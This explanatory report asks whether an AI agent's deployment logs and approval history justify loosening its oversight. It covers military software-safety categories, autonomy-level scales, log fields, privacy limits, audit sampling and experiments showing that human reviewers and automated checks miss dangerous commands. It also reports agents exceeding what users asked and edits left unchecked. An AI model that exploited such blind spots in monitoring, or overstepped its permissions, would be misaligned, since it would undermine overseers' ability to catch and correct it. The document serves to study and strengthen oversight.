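# Deployment logs and service history as evidence for changing an AI agent's autonomy grade

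## What is an autonomy grade, and what would it mean to change it on the strength of logs?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in some environment, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or placing orders. It acts through programs that engineers call tools. An agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has to be followed by somebody first. Organisations that use agents therefore limit what an agent may do without a person's approval. Many also keep a deployment log, which records the agent's actions, its requests for help, what people approved and refused, and how things turned out.

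An autonomy grade is, loosely, a label that either fixes such a limit or follows from it. After a few months of logs without an accident, somebody will want to change the grade based on that record. Whether the record justifies the change depends partly on statistics and partly on what the grade measures, and people use the term "autonomy grade" for at least two different kinds of scale.

An invented company uses an agent to look after its servers. The agent proposes changes (restart this machine, install that patch, delete those old files), and a person must approve each one before it runs. Over six months and 400 sessions, the agent makes 20,000 proposals. People approve 19,400, which the agent carries out, and refuse the other 600. Nobody records any serious harm. The system's owner calculates an approval rate of 97 per cent, which could reflect good proposals or inattentive reviewers,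 and wants to drop the approval step.

### Grading software by its control over a hazard

The older kind of scale comes from the US military. The Department of Defense issued *MIL-STD-882E*, its standard practice for system safety, in 2012. An amended edition, Change 1, appeared in September 2023 as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The standard covers hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event that causes death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment.

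In a talk also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, Smith (2012), of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, summarized the software part in four steps. The steps are to start from a known hazard, work out how much control the software has over it, combine that control with the severity of the possible mishap to determine how much checking the software needs, and then see whether anyone did the checking.

The second step uses five software control categories, which run from the most control to the least:

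- **Category 1, autonomous.** The software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nobody and nothing has a prearranged way to notice a fault and step in before the mishap.
- **Category 2, semi-autonomous.** The software has control, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect the problem and limit it. A display also belongs here if an operator must act on it at once and a failure of the display would let the mishap happen.
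- **Category 3, redundant fault tolerant.** The software issues a command, but a "control entity", such as a human operator, has to complete it. Redundant and independent mechanisms must also cover each hazardous condition. Software that supplies information for critical decisions can fall here too, given the same redundancy.
- **Category 4, influential.** The software gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap doesn't depend on the operator's doing anything.
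- **Category 5, no safety impact.** The software neither controls anything dangerous nor supplies information that bears on safety.

A category applies to one software function in its setting, not to a whole product. An agent that summarises error messages and deletes databases has at least two functions to grade. Whitford (2015) says in *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial* that the category, like the severity, may also differ for each way a function can fail, since running at the wrong moment and failing to stop are separate problems with separate safeguards.

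Severity has four steps, each with a threshold in injuries, in environmental damage and in money. On the money scale a loss of $10 million or more is Catastrophic, $1 million up to $10 million is Critical, $100,000 up to $1 million is Marginal, and anything less is Negligible. Control and severity together give a software criticality index, in which 1 is the most demanding:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
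|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, no safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is the amount of analysis and testing the developers must do. Index 4 requires safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires that testing to be in-depth and adds analysis of the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. Index 5 requires no safety-specific analysis or testing once safety engineers have judged that the function has no bearing on safety. The matrix doesn't include a failure rate because, according to the standard, historical data cannot supply one for software.

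To place the invented agent in a cell, suppose that its worst credible mistake is a bad change that takes down the company's main database and would cost $2 million, which counts as Critical. With the approval step in place, the agent issues a command and a person completes it, which satisfies the first half of category 3. The second half is harder to satisfy because one person clicking "approve" is not redundant, and isn't obviously independent if he sees only the agent's own account of the change. Whitford tells engineers who want to claim category 3 to document the redundancies and how they deal with each type of failure. Suppose the company can do this because it also has tested backups and an automatic block on destructive commands. Category 3 and Critical give index 3, so the company must analyze the requirements and architecture and do in-depth testing.

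If the owner removes the approval step and keeps the backups and the block, the function moves to category 2 and the index to 2, and the company must also analyse the design. If the backups and the block wouldn't act in time, the function is in category 1, the index is 1, and the company must analyse the code too. Skipping this work doesn't lower the index. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, the programme manager (the official answerable for the system) must then either pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk, recorded as High at index 1 and Serious at index 2. Skipping seems to be common. Whitford (2015), in *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, observed that programmes often stop analysing once they have the index, then label some requirements "safety" and test those, which gives enough evidence for index 3 at best.

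The result depends heavily on the severity thresholds. If the worst mistake had cost $50,000, it would count as Negligible, and dropping the approval step would not change the index, because categories 1 to 4 all give index 4 in that column. Yet a $50,000 loss may be a disaster for a small firm. The standard allows other thresholds if the proper authority formally approves them. Similarly, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), from the military services' joint software safety body (JS-SSA), permits changes to the rigor tasks if both the buyer and the developer agree. It is presented as suitable outside defence too. An owner who is keen to drop a safeguard probably shouldn't choose the thresholds alone.

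The standard was written for weapons and vehicles, and it fits a server agent imperfectly. Its definition of monetary loss lists repairs, clean-up, injuries and fines but omits lost business, which is most of what a database outage costs. Its categories are worded for hardware. A speaker at a 2023 conference of the NDIA, the US defence industry's association, noted that the standard had no guidance on AI and was under revision. Analysing an agent's code also covers only the program around the model, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can review line by line.

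Still, the borrowing has some precedent. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), a set of rules for an Air Force test centre that builds on Change 1, applies system safety methods to servers and network switches and counts downtime as a harm in its own right. It also limits how far a human check can lower a mishap's likelihood rating. Because it puts the human error rate in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1, analysts who rely on a person as a main safeguard can't rate the mishap as less likely than level C, which the parent standard calls "Occasional". This rules out the rarer levels Remote and Improbable, however careful the reviewer is.

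### Grading an agent by the role of its user

The newer kind of scale is based on the person's role. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the role left to the user, who may be another AI agent. To show that the levels are a matter of design, they hold constant the model, the tools, the environment and the request, which is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

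At level 1 the user is an *operator*. She plans the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. At level 2 she is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work, though she can take over the agent's share at any moment. At level 3 she is a *consultant*. The agent does most of the work and asks her which literature to pursue. She can comment, pause it or request changes, but she can no longer take over its work. At level 4 she is an *approver*. The agent contacts her only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs her to approve something consequential, and she can list in advance the kinds of action that require her consent. At level 5 she is an *observer*. She can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but otherwise she waits for the finished report.

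Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has the reverse. Their five user roles don't account for harm, unlike the military scale, where the same loss of supervision leaves the index unchanged in the Negligible column but moves it by up to two steps in the Critical column.

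The invented server agent is hard to place on Feng and colleagues' scale. It must get consent before every action, which is a level 1 control, and Feng and colleagues give this rule as an example of low autonomy in a capable agent. But it also does its own planning, which no level 1 agent does. The company's people spend all day approving its actions, which resembles the "approver" role at level 4, but a level 4 approver hears only about blockers and consequential actions. Level 4 fits if every server change counts as consequential. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*. They ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click, and they suspect that the answer depends on which actions need approval.

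The agent's grade after the change is easier to determine than its grade before. If the owner drops the approval step but the agent still stops when it gets stuck, or before running any of a short list of dangerous commands, it is at level 4. If people can only watch the agent and shut it down, it is at level 5.

### What "raising the grade" means

The scales are numbered in opposite directions. Full autonomy is category 1 on the military scale and level 5 on the other, while index 1 means the strictest checking. The Air Force test centre has renamed the categories A to E, which distinguishes them from the index. "Raise the agent's grade" could mean "let it do more by itself" or "make it pass more checks", so two people could agree to it and want opposite things.

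This report uses two terms to avoid ambiguity. An agent's *autonomy level* is how much it may do without a person's agreement, so raising it gives the agent more freedom. An *assurance grade* sets how much checking a system must pass, given its authority and the harm it could do, and a *stricter* grade means more checking. The five user roles are autonomy levels. The criticality index is an assurance grade, and the software control category is one of its two inputs.

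In the matrix, giving an agent more freedom never reduces the scrutiny it needs. Moving up a column from category 3 to category 1 leaves the index unchanged or makes it stricter, and in the Critical column the index goes from 3 to 1. This runs against the common intuition that after six clean months an agent, like a trusted employee, has earned both more freedom and less scrutiny. The usual way to make the grade less strict is to add safeguards. For functions at index 1, Whitford recommends looking for redundancies in the design that would reduce the scrutiny required. He cites the Boeing 777, whose primary flight software runs in three similar channels, each with three dissimilar computing lanes programmed in different languages.

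### Three questions for one log

The owner's 20,000 entries could be evidence on three separate questions, and it is easy to present an answer to one as an answer to another.

**How much authority does the agent in fact have?** This depends on what the set-up lets the agent do without anyone stopping it. Cihon and colleagues try to assess this without running the agent, by reading the code that connects the model to its tools. They score the agent's possible impact (which actions it can take, and in what environment) and the oversight it is under (how the steps are organised, whether a person must respond, and what people can see). Three raters scored ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Their overall agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was only 0.30 for the actions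 a system could take, partly because developers add their own tools.

Settings can also be misleading about an agent's autonomy. In AutoGen, a developer can require human input after every step, but the agent may still continue after a delay if it also has an automatic reply. A log can reveal this, since a single unapproved change proves that the agent can make them. A log with no unapproved changes is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the agent may never have tried.

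The log gives a count of the agent's failures, but working out how often it fails also requires the number of changes that ran and a description of the conditions. A human reviewer approved each of the 19,400 changes before it ran. If the reviewers rejected the dangerous ones, the clean record reflects their work as well as the agent's. Assuming the approval step worked, no change in the log ran without approval, so the log contains no direct evidence of how the agent performs under the arrangement the owner is proposing.

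**How much authority should it have?** This one isn't a measurement. It turns on how bad the worst mistake would be (which six quiet months don't reveal), on what other safeguards exist, on how much the reviewers' time is worth, and on who pays when something breaks. Feng and colleagues are right, I think it fair to add on their behalf,

 to treat it as a design decision. They would keep a capable agent at level 1 or 2 where the user wants to learn the work herself, and they see a case for level 5 in a sealed test environment, where mistakes can't reach the outside world.

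Even careful people confuse these questions. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then with increasing help from a user, until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its autonomy level, so an agent that succeeds alone is assigned level 5. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability. The test measures how little supervision the agent needs to finish its tasks, which belongs under the second question, but calling the result an autonomy level makes it sound like an answer to the first or the third.

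The answers can also change independently. Suppose the owner searches the log and finds one harmless restart that no person approved. The count of serious failures is still zero, and nobody has changed their mind about how much freedom the agent should have. But the agent was placed in category 3 on the basis that a person completes every command, and that isn't true of restarts. Until somebody prevents restarts without approval, the restart function belongs in category 2 or 1, and it needs a stricter assurance grade if a bad restart could cause a Critical loss.

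## What do agent logs record, and what do privacy and sampling leave out?

The server agent's owner can identify an unapproved restart only if the log records approvals. A log's usefulness as evidence depends on what someone chose to record and which entries the person judging the agent can see.

### One action, field by field

Suppose the agent deletes some old files to free up space on a server. A good log entry for this might read:

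| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | name and version |
| Instruction | free up space on server 12 |
| Tool | delete files |
| Arguments | everything in one folder older than 90 days |
| Approval | accepted, by a user |
| Result | success, 1.2 seconds |
| Later correction | (blank) |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets organisations export log entries from two of its agents, Claude Code for programming and Cowork for office work. Both use the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the names of logging fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends but doesn't require naming the model that produced a response, and it makes the text of the conversation optional. If the model's name is missing, the owner can't tell whether six months of entries describe one model or several. An auditor who doesn't have the conversation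 can see that the agent deleted files but not whether anyone asked it to.

The arguments are what the agent passes to the tool, here the folder and the age limit. OpenTelemetry has a field for them too. An entry without them is close to useless for an audit, since "delete files: success" could describe a routine cleanup or a disastrous loss of data.

Companies have a good reason to leave such content out. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 sessions of a coding agent on the first author's work computer at Intel and found strings resembling passwords or access tokens in 16 of them. Of the 1,326 records affected, 628 were tool arguments. The agent had repeated these strings in its own messages and put them into commands.

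According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's log records the source of each approval decision, which may be a configuration rule, a hook (a script that runs automatically) or a user, and distinguishes a user's permanent permissions from temporary ones. A deletion can therefore be logged as "accepted" without anyone having looked at it. Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, also stores how long the agent waited for the user's answer. Neither log shows what the user read before answering.

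"Success" in the result field means the tool ran without an error. The log would record the deletion as a success even if the folder held the only copy of last year's invoices. The field can also be wrong about whether anything happened, if the software writes the entry when the agent makes a request and doesn't wait for the outcome. Khan and K S found that 40 of 3,548 requested file edits (1.1 per cent) never took effect.

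The table has no field for whether the deletion was right. OpenTelemetry defines a field for an evaluator's verdict, with values such as "correct" and "incorrect", but somebody has to provide the evaluator. Khan and K S measured how often their agent's work had received even a basic check, using a set of rules to recognise checks such as running the edited program or opening the edited page. Only 0.9 per cent of the agent's 20,577 tool executions failed, but the rules found no check after the last edit in 25.1 per cent of the 893 episodes in which it had changed code.

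The first author then inspected 30 episodes under each label without knowing the label. The rules had been right about 25 of the 30 "unverified" episodes and 29 of the 30 "verified" ones. Correcting for both kinds of error puts the unverified share at 0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033, or 23.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 17.1 to 35.7. An earlier version of the rules had labelled 42.1 per cent of the episodes unverified, compared with 25.1 per cent under this version, partly because it ignored some quick checks that the agent used a lot. This is one developer's work, and an unchecked edit may be good. Still, a log with 99 per cent "success" left the quality of roughly a quarter of the coding episodes unknown.

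Later corrections mostly happen in other systems. If an engineer restores the invoices from a backup on Thursday, the backup system and perhaps a support ticket record it, but the agent's log doesn't. To relate agents' behaviour to productivity, jellyfishresearch's *AI Agent Autonomy* combined Claude Code's log with data from GitHub, where programmers store and review code. The delay can also be long. In Khan and K S's sessions, the median gap between one session writing a file and another reading it was 8.8 days. The invented company bases its statement that nobody recorded any serious harm on 19,400 blanks in that last field. A blank can mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody connected the repair with the agent.

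### What a model provider can see

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sources of agent records. One is the public API, through which outside developers send requests to Claude from their own programs. Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from this traffic. Claude read each call together with the developer's instructions and the preceding conversation, and scored the action's risk and the agent's independence from 1 to 10. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores. Most actions carried little risk, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible.

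Anthropic cannot reliably tell which calls belong to the same piece of work, which is the main weakness of these data. Each call includes the steps that came before it but not the ones that followed. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder, then notices ten steps later and restores it. If the sample includes the deletion call, that call will show the mistake but not the repair. A harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps is similarly hard to recognise from a single step.

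The other source, Claude Code, is Anthropic's own product, so Anthropic can link the requests and follow a session from start to finish. It can therefore time each turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Whole sessions also show when users interrupt the agent and when it stops to ask a question. They don't show whether the work was good, and for its own employees' sessions Anthropic had Claude judge that too. Nearly all Claude Code work is programming, which is unusually easy to test. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, but they are also all from Claude Code.

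Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. The invented server agent makes 50 proposals per session, so its 400 sessions contain 20,000 calls. An invoice-paying agent that makes two calls per session would produce only 800 in the same number of sessions. A random sample of calls would include the server agent's calls 25 times as often as the invoice agent's, even if a wrong payment did more harm than a wrong restart. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, and some of that share may come from the many small steps that coding takes.

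Anthropic lists further gaps in its data. Its traffic includes no agents built on other companies' models, and it can't see whether a customer's staff review an agent's output after it leaves the API. Some of the traffic also comes from tests. The riskiest cluster among the published examples, with an average risk score of 6.0, involved hidden code for stealing access keys, and Anthropic believes that many such calls came from security evaluations. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered were real. Test traffic can mislead an assessor because failures in tests inflate the apparent danger, while a long run of harmless actions in a simulator is weak evidence about live use.

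Privacy rules prevent Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying API data, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could. Claude sometimes detected a person's involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. In a study that let outsiders use the same kind of analysis, Anthropic found that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are "hard to catch" when nobody can read the original conversations. Some questions worked well on a public set of conversations but failed on real Claude traffic.

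Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if Claude is asked to find a fault in every conversation, it will find one, however small. The published accuracy tests covered only the topics of conversations, not the judgements of a model's behaviour that someone grading an agent would want. Anthropic recommends against using the clusters to estimate how common a harm is.

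### How aggregation hides the rare case

The tool for this kind of analysis is Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns conversations into statistics:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together.
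3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another check by a model removes any summary that still contains them.

Clio reconstructed the mix of topics in 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics at 94 per cent accuracy, against 5 per cent for random guessing. It is good for learning what people commonly do, but Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns" and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

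Minimum group sizes and averaging can hide rare, destructive calls. Suppose, hypothetically, that one tool call in 100,000 destroys something irreplaceable, so a sample of a million calls contains about ten of these. If the minimum group size is 50 and the ten calls form their own group, they are left out of the published clusters. If they are instead grouped with 4,990 routine deletions that have an average risk score of 2, a score of 9 for each of the ten raises the group's average only to 2.01. An assessor reading the published clusters would see a large group that appears to be about clearing out old files.

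The provider sets the thresholds as a matter of policy and can lift them. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic does so when it looks for abuse. A small number of authorised staff can then trace results back to individual accounts, and they have used this to find networks of automated accounts producing spam. Even without the thresholds, grouping by similarity remains weak on unusual cases. The larger obstacle for outsiders is that the provider does not release the version that includes rare cases.

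Stronger privacy protections may make future published data safer for users but even less informative about rare failures. Before Anthropic released data from its outside studies, it asked a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users. The team identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) disputes that layers of informal protection like Clio's are enough without a formal privacy guarantee.

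### Who holds which part of the record

For a single deletion, the model provider has the request and the response, unless it has agreed with the customer to retain nothing. The deployer, here the company with the servers, has the approvals, backups and complaints, and knows whether the server was live or a test machine. An outside assessor has only what the provider and deployer share.

Outside researchers have had little access to these records so far. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, each ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran the questions and gave the groups counts and cluster descriptions, but no conversations. It says it had no say in the findings, though it redacted or removed 1.8 per cent of METR's clusters. On misuse, it withheld only descriptions of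 how users had got round its safeguards, which is understandable, but anyone assessing those safeguards would want to see them.

None of the three samples included API customers or business customers on Team or Enterprise plans. METR's came only from consumer users of Claude Code who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, so the invented company would not be in it. Even Anthropic's internal safety runs exclude certain accounts with no-retention agreements. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that Claude Code's log export is opt-in, so a deployer that never turned it on has no exported logs to show.

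It's hard to know which way the missing records skew the evidence. Organisations with confidential data have the strongest reason to refuse retention, and their agents' mistakes may well be the more serious ones. Suppose a tenth of all agent actions run under no-retention terms and go badly wrong once in 1,000 times, while the rest do so once in 10,000. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or 1.9 in 10,000. That is nearly double the rate in the visible records, and collecting more of those records wouldn't reduce the gap.

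### What the law requires and restricts

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help run electricity supplies or select job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An agent that looks after an ordinary company's servers probably isn't high-risk anyway, so the company keeps a log by choice.

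Data protection law, by contrast, applies now. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has covered any information about an identifiable person since May 2018, and an approval log contains a lot of it. According to Niemi, every event that Claude Code and Cowork export includes the user's e-mail address, and Anthropic's own documentation includes instructions for grouping events by user. A company that keeps such a log must therefore have a specified purpose for it, collect no more than that purpose needs, and delete entries once it no longer needs them. The deletion rule makes it harder to build up years of service history, at least while the entries name people.

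Data that would show whether reviewers check the agent's proposals, such as how many seconds each reviewer takes, are also data about how the reviewers do their jobs. An employer that collected these data to judge the agent can't freely reuse them to judge the staff, and national employment law may add restrictions. If the employer had an AI system rate the reviewers from the log, that system would also be high-risk under the AI Act, and from December 2027 the employer would have to inform the workers and their representatives before using it.

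The Regulation does not apply to anonymous data. Anthropic tests its releases against three criteria from draft guidelines of the European Data Protection Board: the data contain no combination of attributes unique to one person, nobody can match them with information held elsewhere, and they support no specific conclusion about an individual. But an assessor investigating the lost invoices wants to isolate one deletion, match it with the backup system's records and find out who approved it. If the company replaces its reviewers' names with codes, the assessor can still do most of this, but the entries remain personal data as long as somebody could reverse the code.

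### Auditing 200 changes

Unlike the provider and the outside researchers, the deployer can read the log. Suppose the company draws 200 of the 19,400 executed changes at random. An engineer examines each one using the whole session and the later repair records, and finds no bad ones.

If a share *p* of all the changes were bad, the chance of drawing 200 good ones would be about (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is 1.49 per cent, and lower for any larger share. The company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1.5 per cent of the changes are bad, or roughly 290 of the 19,400. To conclude with the same confidence that fewer than 20 were bad, the engineer would have to examine about 2,700 changes and find every one of them good.

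The way she draws the changes matters because mistakes tend to cluster. An agent that has misunderstood a server will go on misunderstanding it for the rest of the session. Four complete sessions would be easier for her to read and would also contain about 200 executed changes, but if all four were clean, they would count as only four independent observations. By the same formula, up to 53 per cent of all sessions could still contain a bad change.

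Missing fields also weaken the result. If 30 of the 200 entries have lost their arguments, only 170 clean results remain, and the bound rises to about 1.75 per cent, or 340 changes. Even this bound assumes that the gaps are unrelated to the mistakes. A privacy filter that deletes any argument containing a password would break that assumption, because it removes evidence specifically from the changes that involve passwords.

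A random audit is also unlikely to find a single disaster. If one of the 19,400 changes was catastrophic, a sample of 200 has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. The company would do better to sort the log by consequence first. If its agent had the same share of irreversible actions as Anthropic's API sample, 0.8 per cent, the log would contain about 155 of them, and a random 200 would include one or two. Reviewing all 155 takes less work than the random audit and leaves no sampling error for irreversible actions, provided that the log still has the arguments needed to identify them.

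## Does a high approval rate show that a person is checking the agent?

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click through by reflex (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The server agent has the same approval rate, but its owner takes it to mean that people looked at the agent's work and nearly always found it good.

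It supports this reading by noting that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, against 3 per cent of single permission requests, so they are clearly willing to say no. But a user may reject a sound plan because she wanted a different design, whereas a permission prompt is mostly about whether one command may run. The gap suggests that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show how many of the approved commands they should have refused. Some users may also feel that they have done their checking after reviewing a plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

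An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93 per cent. Neither article explains how Anthropic counted approvals, but if the two figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7 in 100 to 3 in 100. The rate alone doesn't show why. Users may have grown more tired and checked commands less carefully, Claude may have proposed better commands, or the mix of prompts may have changed as users altered their permission settings.

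### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic also ran an experiment that directly measured whether people check the agent. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval could do no damage.

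The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, an AI model that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The check blocked 937, or 89 per cent, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

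The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Putting a tester behind the check would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the check's, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed, rather than 6. The testers and the check tended to miss the same commands, so a tester is a weaker second safeguard than one would expect from the two separate percentages.

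These numbers warrant caution. Anthropic published them in the announcement that made the check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people protecting an employer's database have more reason to read a prompt. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random, so the testers who had already passed 50 prompts may have been faster clickers anyway. It also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands.

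The commands were also obvious, a limitation that probably makes the human reviewers look better than they are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

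Real cases are harder for the automated check as well. In Anthropic's earlier article, the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic conceded there that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the server agent makes such changes.

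Anthropic also has some evidence from real sessions that its safety system flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those under the automated check. An AI model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from users who had agreed to share data. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. People who choose manual approval may also do different work.

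### Complacency and fatigue in independent studies

Automation complacency is the tendency of people supervising a machine to watch it less closely because it usually works. Approval fatigue occurs when frequent prompts wear down a person's attention to each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking a person to approve each action.

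Recent experiments by researchers outside the big AI companies found better reviewing than Anthropic did, but reviewers still missed many unsafe requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests and 91.7 per cent of the safe ones, and their median decision took 16 seconds. Another group saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and the relevant earlier steps. This group approved 24.2 per cent of the unsafe requests and 85.8 per cent of the safe ones, and its median decision took 33 seconds.

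Much of the failure with the conventional prompt therefore came from a lack of information. In one example, an agent asks to send an approved recipient a file that it built from data the user had said must not be sent out, and the file's name doesn't reveal this.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people from outside the software industry on a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1 per cent of the required ones. When participants first wrote general rules instead, only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions were blocked. People felt similarly in control under both arrangements, so a reviewer's assurance that the process works is poor evidence that it does.

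Confidence was no better a guide for programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers were given coding tasks in which an agent sometimes produced a hidden defect that passed the supplied tests. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so the difference is only weak evidence that alertness fades quickly.

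Anthropic's testers may have caught so much less partly because they rarely met anything bad. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's exceeded the task, so participants had a reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers met one planted command in a whole session, while trying to get on with other work. The server agent's reviewers are probably closer to the testers' situation, although they know their own servers.

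### What one approval is worth

Suppose that 1 per cent of an agent's proposals are dangerous, and that a reviewer approves 98 per cent of the safe ones and catches dangerous ones at the testers' rate of 13.6 per cent. Out of 10,000 proposals, the reviewer approves about 86 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,702 of the 9,900 safe ones. About 0.88 per cent of the approved proposals (86 out of 9,788) are then dangerous, compared with 1 per cent of proposals before review.

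A reviewer who catches 90 per cent approves 10 dangerous proposals and the same 9,702 safe ones, which brings the chance down to about 0.10 per cent. In general, if *d* is the share of proposals that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *s* the share of safe proposals approved, the danger left after approval is

*d*(1 − *c*) / [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)*s*].

The strength of an approval as evidence of safety depends on the ratio (1 − *c*)/*s*, which is the reviewer's approval rate for dangerous proposals divided by the rate for safe ones. The ratio is 0.864/0.98, or 0.88, for the testers and 0.10 for the careful reviewer. Someone who refuses 3 per cent of proposals at random has a ratio of 1, so his approval carries no information, even though his approval rate is 97 per cent, the same as the company's.

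The same formula makes the experiments roughly comparable. In each row, 1 per cent of proposals are bad before review:

| Reviewer | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved | Bad share after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, 50 or more prompts in | 95% | 98% (assumed) | 0.97% |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 86.4% | 98% (assumed) | 0.88% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60% |
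| Yan, asked about every action | 40.3% | 94.1% | 0.43% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28% |
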